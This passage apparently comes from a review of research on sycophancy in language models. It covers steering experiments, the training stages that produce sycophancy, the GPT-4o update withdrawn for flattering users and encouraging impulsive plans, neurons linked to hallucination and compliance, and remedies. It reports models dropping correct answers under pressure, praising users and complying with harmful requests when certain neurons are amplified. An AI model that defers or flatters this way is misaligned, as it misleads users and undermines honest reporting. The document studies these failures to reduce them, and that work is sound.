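Steering the attention heads worked best in both models, but the evidence is stronger for Llama. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, in which case Llama's flips would have fallen from 44 to 21 and Gemma's only from 35 to 31. Steering in a random direction also lowered Llama's rate by 9 points, so part of the drop may come from disturbing the heads in any way. On two other sets of questions, steering reduced the flip rate by 1 to 8 points.

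The side effects were mild at the strength used. Accuracy on first answers rose by 2.4 points in Gemma and fell by 0.6 in Llama. Steering several MLP layers at once was worse and sometimes produced gibberish.

In Gemma, the probe on the residual stream was up to 99.6% accurate, but steering there had almost no effect. Causal tracing was similarly poor at showing where to edit a fact. Genadi and colleagues suggest that attention heads work better because they carry information between tokens. During the second answer, the heads most closely linked to sycophancy attend mainly to the user's objection and the model's own apology.

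The experiment also compared this direction with one that earlier researchers had found for truthful answers. Steering Gemma towards truthfulness made both its first and second answers more accurate but left the flip rate unchanged. The ability to produce a true answer and the tendency to keep it therefore seem at least partly separate.

### Agreement and praise

A steered model may still flatter the user. In one of Genadi and colleagues' examples, the model opens with "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", then repeats its original, correct answer about the T-Rex. Vennemeyer and colleagues show why this can happen by comparing sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim), genuine agreement (repeating a true one) and praise of the user.

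The researchers computed a direction for each behaviour from differences in mean activations. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise differed from both throughout.

The researchers then steered along each direction in turn. Each cell below gives the average change in the intended behaviour in percentage points, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviours in brackets.

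| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

These are averages over all layers, and steering at the best layers had much larger effects. The knowledge filter left almost no sycophantic agreement to remove, so the experiment mainly shows that steering can create it without affecting other behaviours. On the unfiltered TruthfulQA questions, the intended effect was still about 4.5 times the largest side effect.

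If a model's activations differ when it repeats a user's "18 − 12 = 5" and when it repeats "18 − 12 = 6", they contain information about the error even when the model agrees with it. That fits the view that the model doesn't lack the knowledge. But the two kinds of agreement differ only in whether the user is right, so the direction separating them in the activations may partly mark false statements in general rather than deference. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave the relation to honesty open.

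A single sycophancy score can mislead developers. Training a model to stick to its correct answers may leave it just as ready to praise every question, and a crude attempt to reduce agreement could make it contradict users who are right.

### Where sycophancy comes from in training

The most common explanation is preference training. According to Yang and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that people, and the reward models trained on their choices, often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer. That finding establishes an incentive for sycophancy, but not how much the incentive changes a model. To find out, Yang and colleagues tested versions of three open models saved after each stage of training. Each cell gives the percentages after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training, and in the final model, in that order.

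| Benchmark | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval (factual) | 66, 53, 48, 43 | 78, 61, 64, 68 | 59, 51, 45, 46 |
| Perez (opinion) | 71, 92, 92, 92 | 72, 80, 82, 94 | 72, 85, 92, 94 |
| ELEPHANT (social) | 41, 77, 74, 75 | 53, 84, 88, 87 | 48, 75, 74, 74 |

In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned model's score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of them, by an average of 4.2 points.

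The 92% figure understates the importance of the later stages, because a neutral model scores 50% on the Perez questions, not zero. Counting only points above 50, after fine-tuning Tülu had 83% of its preference-trained score and OLMo had 68% of its final score. OLMo's largest rise on these questions, 11.7 points, came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which doesn't use preferences.

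The scores after pretraining are the least reliable. Pretrained models often produced malformed replies, and for ELEPHANT the researchers gave them a plain question-and-answer prompt instead of the chat format. Some of the jump in social sycophancy after fine-tuning may therefore reflect the models learning to give advice at all. The models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion weights.

Yang and colleagues then used their steering directions to score the training data for sycophancy. Examples for fine-tuning and for preference training leaned towards sycophancy about equally, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were also all for fine-tuning. The score may partly measure cheerfulness, since the top datasets contain many words such as "pleased" and "glad".

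Two of their observations are consistent with the older explanation. In all three families, the preferred answers leaned further towards sycophancy than the rejected ones, as Sharma and colleagues' account predicts. And commercial models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so human preferences may have influenced it indirectly.

A deployed system provides evidence on the other side. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. On 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in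 the usual tests and in a trial with users. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed. It does show that changing the reward late in training can make a model much more sycophantic. This is compatible with the results from the open models, where preference training moved the scores in both directions. Sycophancy seems to depend more on what a training stage rewards than on which stage it is.

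### One habit of compliance?

A single habit of supplying what the user seems to want might lead a model both to invent a birthplace when asked for one and to drop a right answer when the user disagrees. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this habit in individual MLP neurons.

They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each answer, they measured how much every neuron contributed to its layer's output. They then trained a classifier to tell wrong answers from right ones using as few neurons as possible, and less than 0.1% of the neurons were enough. On new trivia questions, classifiers using these neurons were right 70–84% of the time across six models, compared with 56–68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. On questions about invented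 things, accuracy ranged from 97% in the best model to 43% in Llama 3.1 8B, where random neurons did better.

To test what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 (off) and 3. As the factor rose, the models generally accepted more false premises, followed more misleading passages, gave way to more objections and complied with more harmful requests. The average rise per unit of the factor was about 3 percentage points in the smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones. In Gemma 3 4B, however, sycophancy first rose and then fell. The same neurons could already detect hallucinations in the pretrained versions of the models, and post-training had changed them little.

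These neurons may mark unfamiliar subjects rather than a tendency to comply, because the researchers chose them using questions that the model got wrong ten times out of ten. Such questions are mostly about facts the model lacks or can't reach. Amplifying the neurons could make familiar facts harder to recall, and the model would then give way more easily.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the first part of the study on two related models with 4 billion weights. Detection worked again, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.97 depending on the questions. Switching the neurons off lowered accuracy slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2% in one model and from 48.6% to 47.7% in the other. In the first model, switching off random neurons from the same layers gave 48.2%, so switching off the chosen neurons lowered accuracy by only about one point more.

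The neurons also didn't have a unique location. The method selected 22 neurons in Gemma, and 19 of them were strongly correlated with neurons it had not selected. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave sets that only partly overlapped, and no neuron appeared in the sets for all three collections of questions. The method finds some of a larger group of neurons that carry the same signal. Cavus and colleagues didn't test sycophancy, so the claim about a shared habit still depends on the original study.

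Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, present evidence that language model failures do not all come from a single habit. They sorted a model's internal features into 270 groups and compared which were active in normal and faulty answers. Sycophancy and failures to refuse mostly involved groups linked to control of the model's behaviour, while they class hallucination and social bias as failures in how the model represents facts and people. But they also found two forms of hallucination. On TruthfulQA, false answers were associated with weak checking of what the model had retrieved, which looks more like a failure of control.

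A shared tendency may therefore contribute to sycophancy and to some hallucinations, but the evidence doesn't support treating them as one fault. A developer who reduces one still has to measure the other.

### Comparing the remedies

Changing the training data has the strongest recent evidence. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, saw the score and tried again. The score was the share of the possible improvement achieved:

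(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A rise from 0.40 to 0.55, for example, closes a quarter of the gap. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean across several benchmarks, so a method that improved results on one and worsened them on another scored zero.

For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The rules barred the agents from copying answers from a stronger model, so the improvement came almost entirely from answers the model could already give. The best method also reduced sycophancy on a benchmark the agents never saw, in which a user keeps pressing a false assumption over several turns.

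However, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap in two runs with the full set-up. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten projects. These drops were within the margin of error, but the check could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains last after long further training on other tasks.

Preference training can increase or reduce sycophancy, as the open models and GPT-4o show. To reduce it, training needs preferred answers that politely disagree with the user, and others in which the model changes its answer because the user is right. Without the second kind, a model could lower its flip rate by rejecting correct objections too.

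Steering requires access to the model's internals, and a good prompt may work just as well. In Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, the best steering method and the best prompt both scored 0.33 on a measure of social sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B, where lower is better. An older steering method scored 0.43. The test used only 50 scenarios and the scores varied widely, so these differences are weak evidence for ranking the methods.

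### Adding facts or deleting data

Teaching a model more facts should do little to fix this failure, because the model has already given the right answer. Genadi and colleagues' results with Gemma support this indirectly. Telling the model to be truthful raised its accuracy on first answers from 52.4% to 62.8%, but the model still abandoned 40.7% of its right answers when the user objected. The instruction drew on facts the model already had, so the experiment didn't directly test adding new ones.

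Answers the model is unsure of are the likely exception. If further training on a fact raised the model's confidence from 60% to 95%, an objection should no longer be enough to change its answer. A document in the prompt might have a similar effect.

Deleting data about the disputed fact would make the model more likely to get it wrong. Deleting sycophantic examples makes more sense. Yang and colleagues' scores suggest which datasets to examine first, but they didn't test this deletion by retraining a model. Deference is also a propensity, like toxicity, so filtering may not remove it permanently.

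A direct comparison would use two copies of one model and a list of questions on which the model sometimes abandons a correct answer after an objection. One copy would train on varied documents about the facts those questions cover. The other would train on conversations about unrelated facts, in which the assistant keeps right answers and corrects wrong ones. If the first copy resisted objections as well as the second, insecure knowledge would explain more of sycophancy than deference does.
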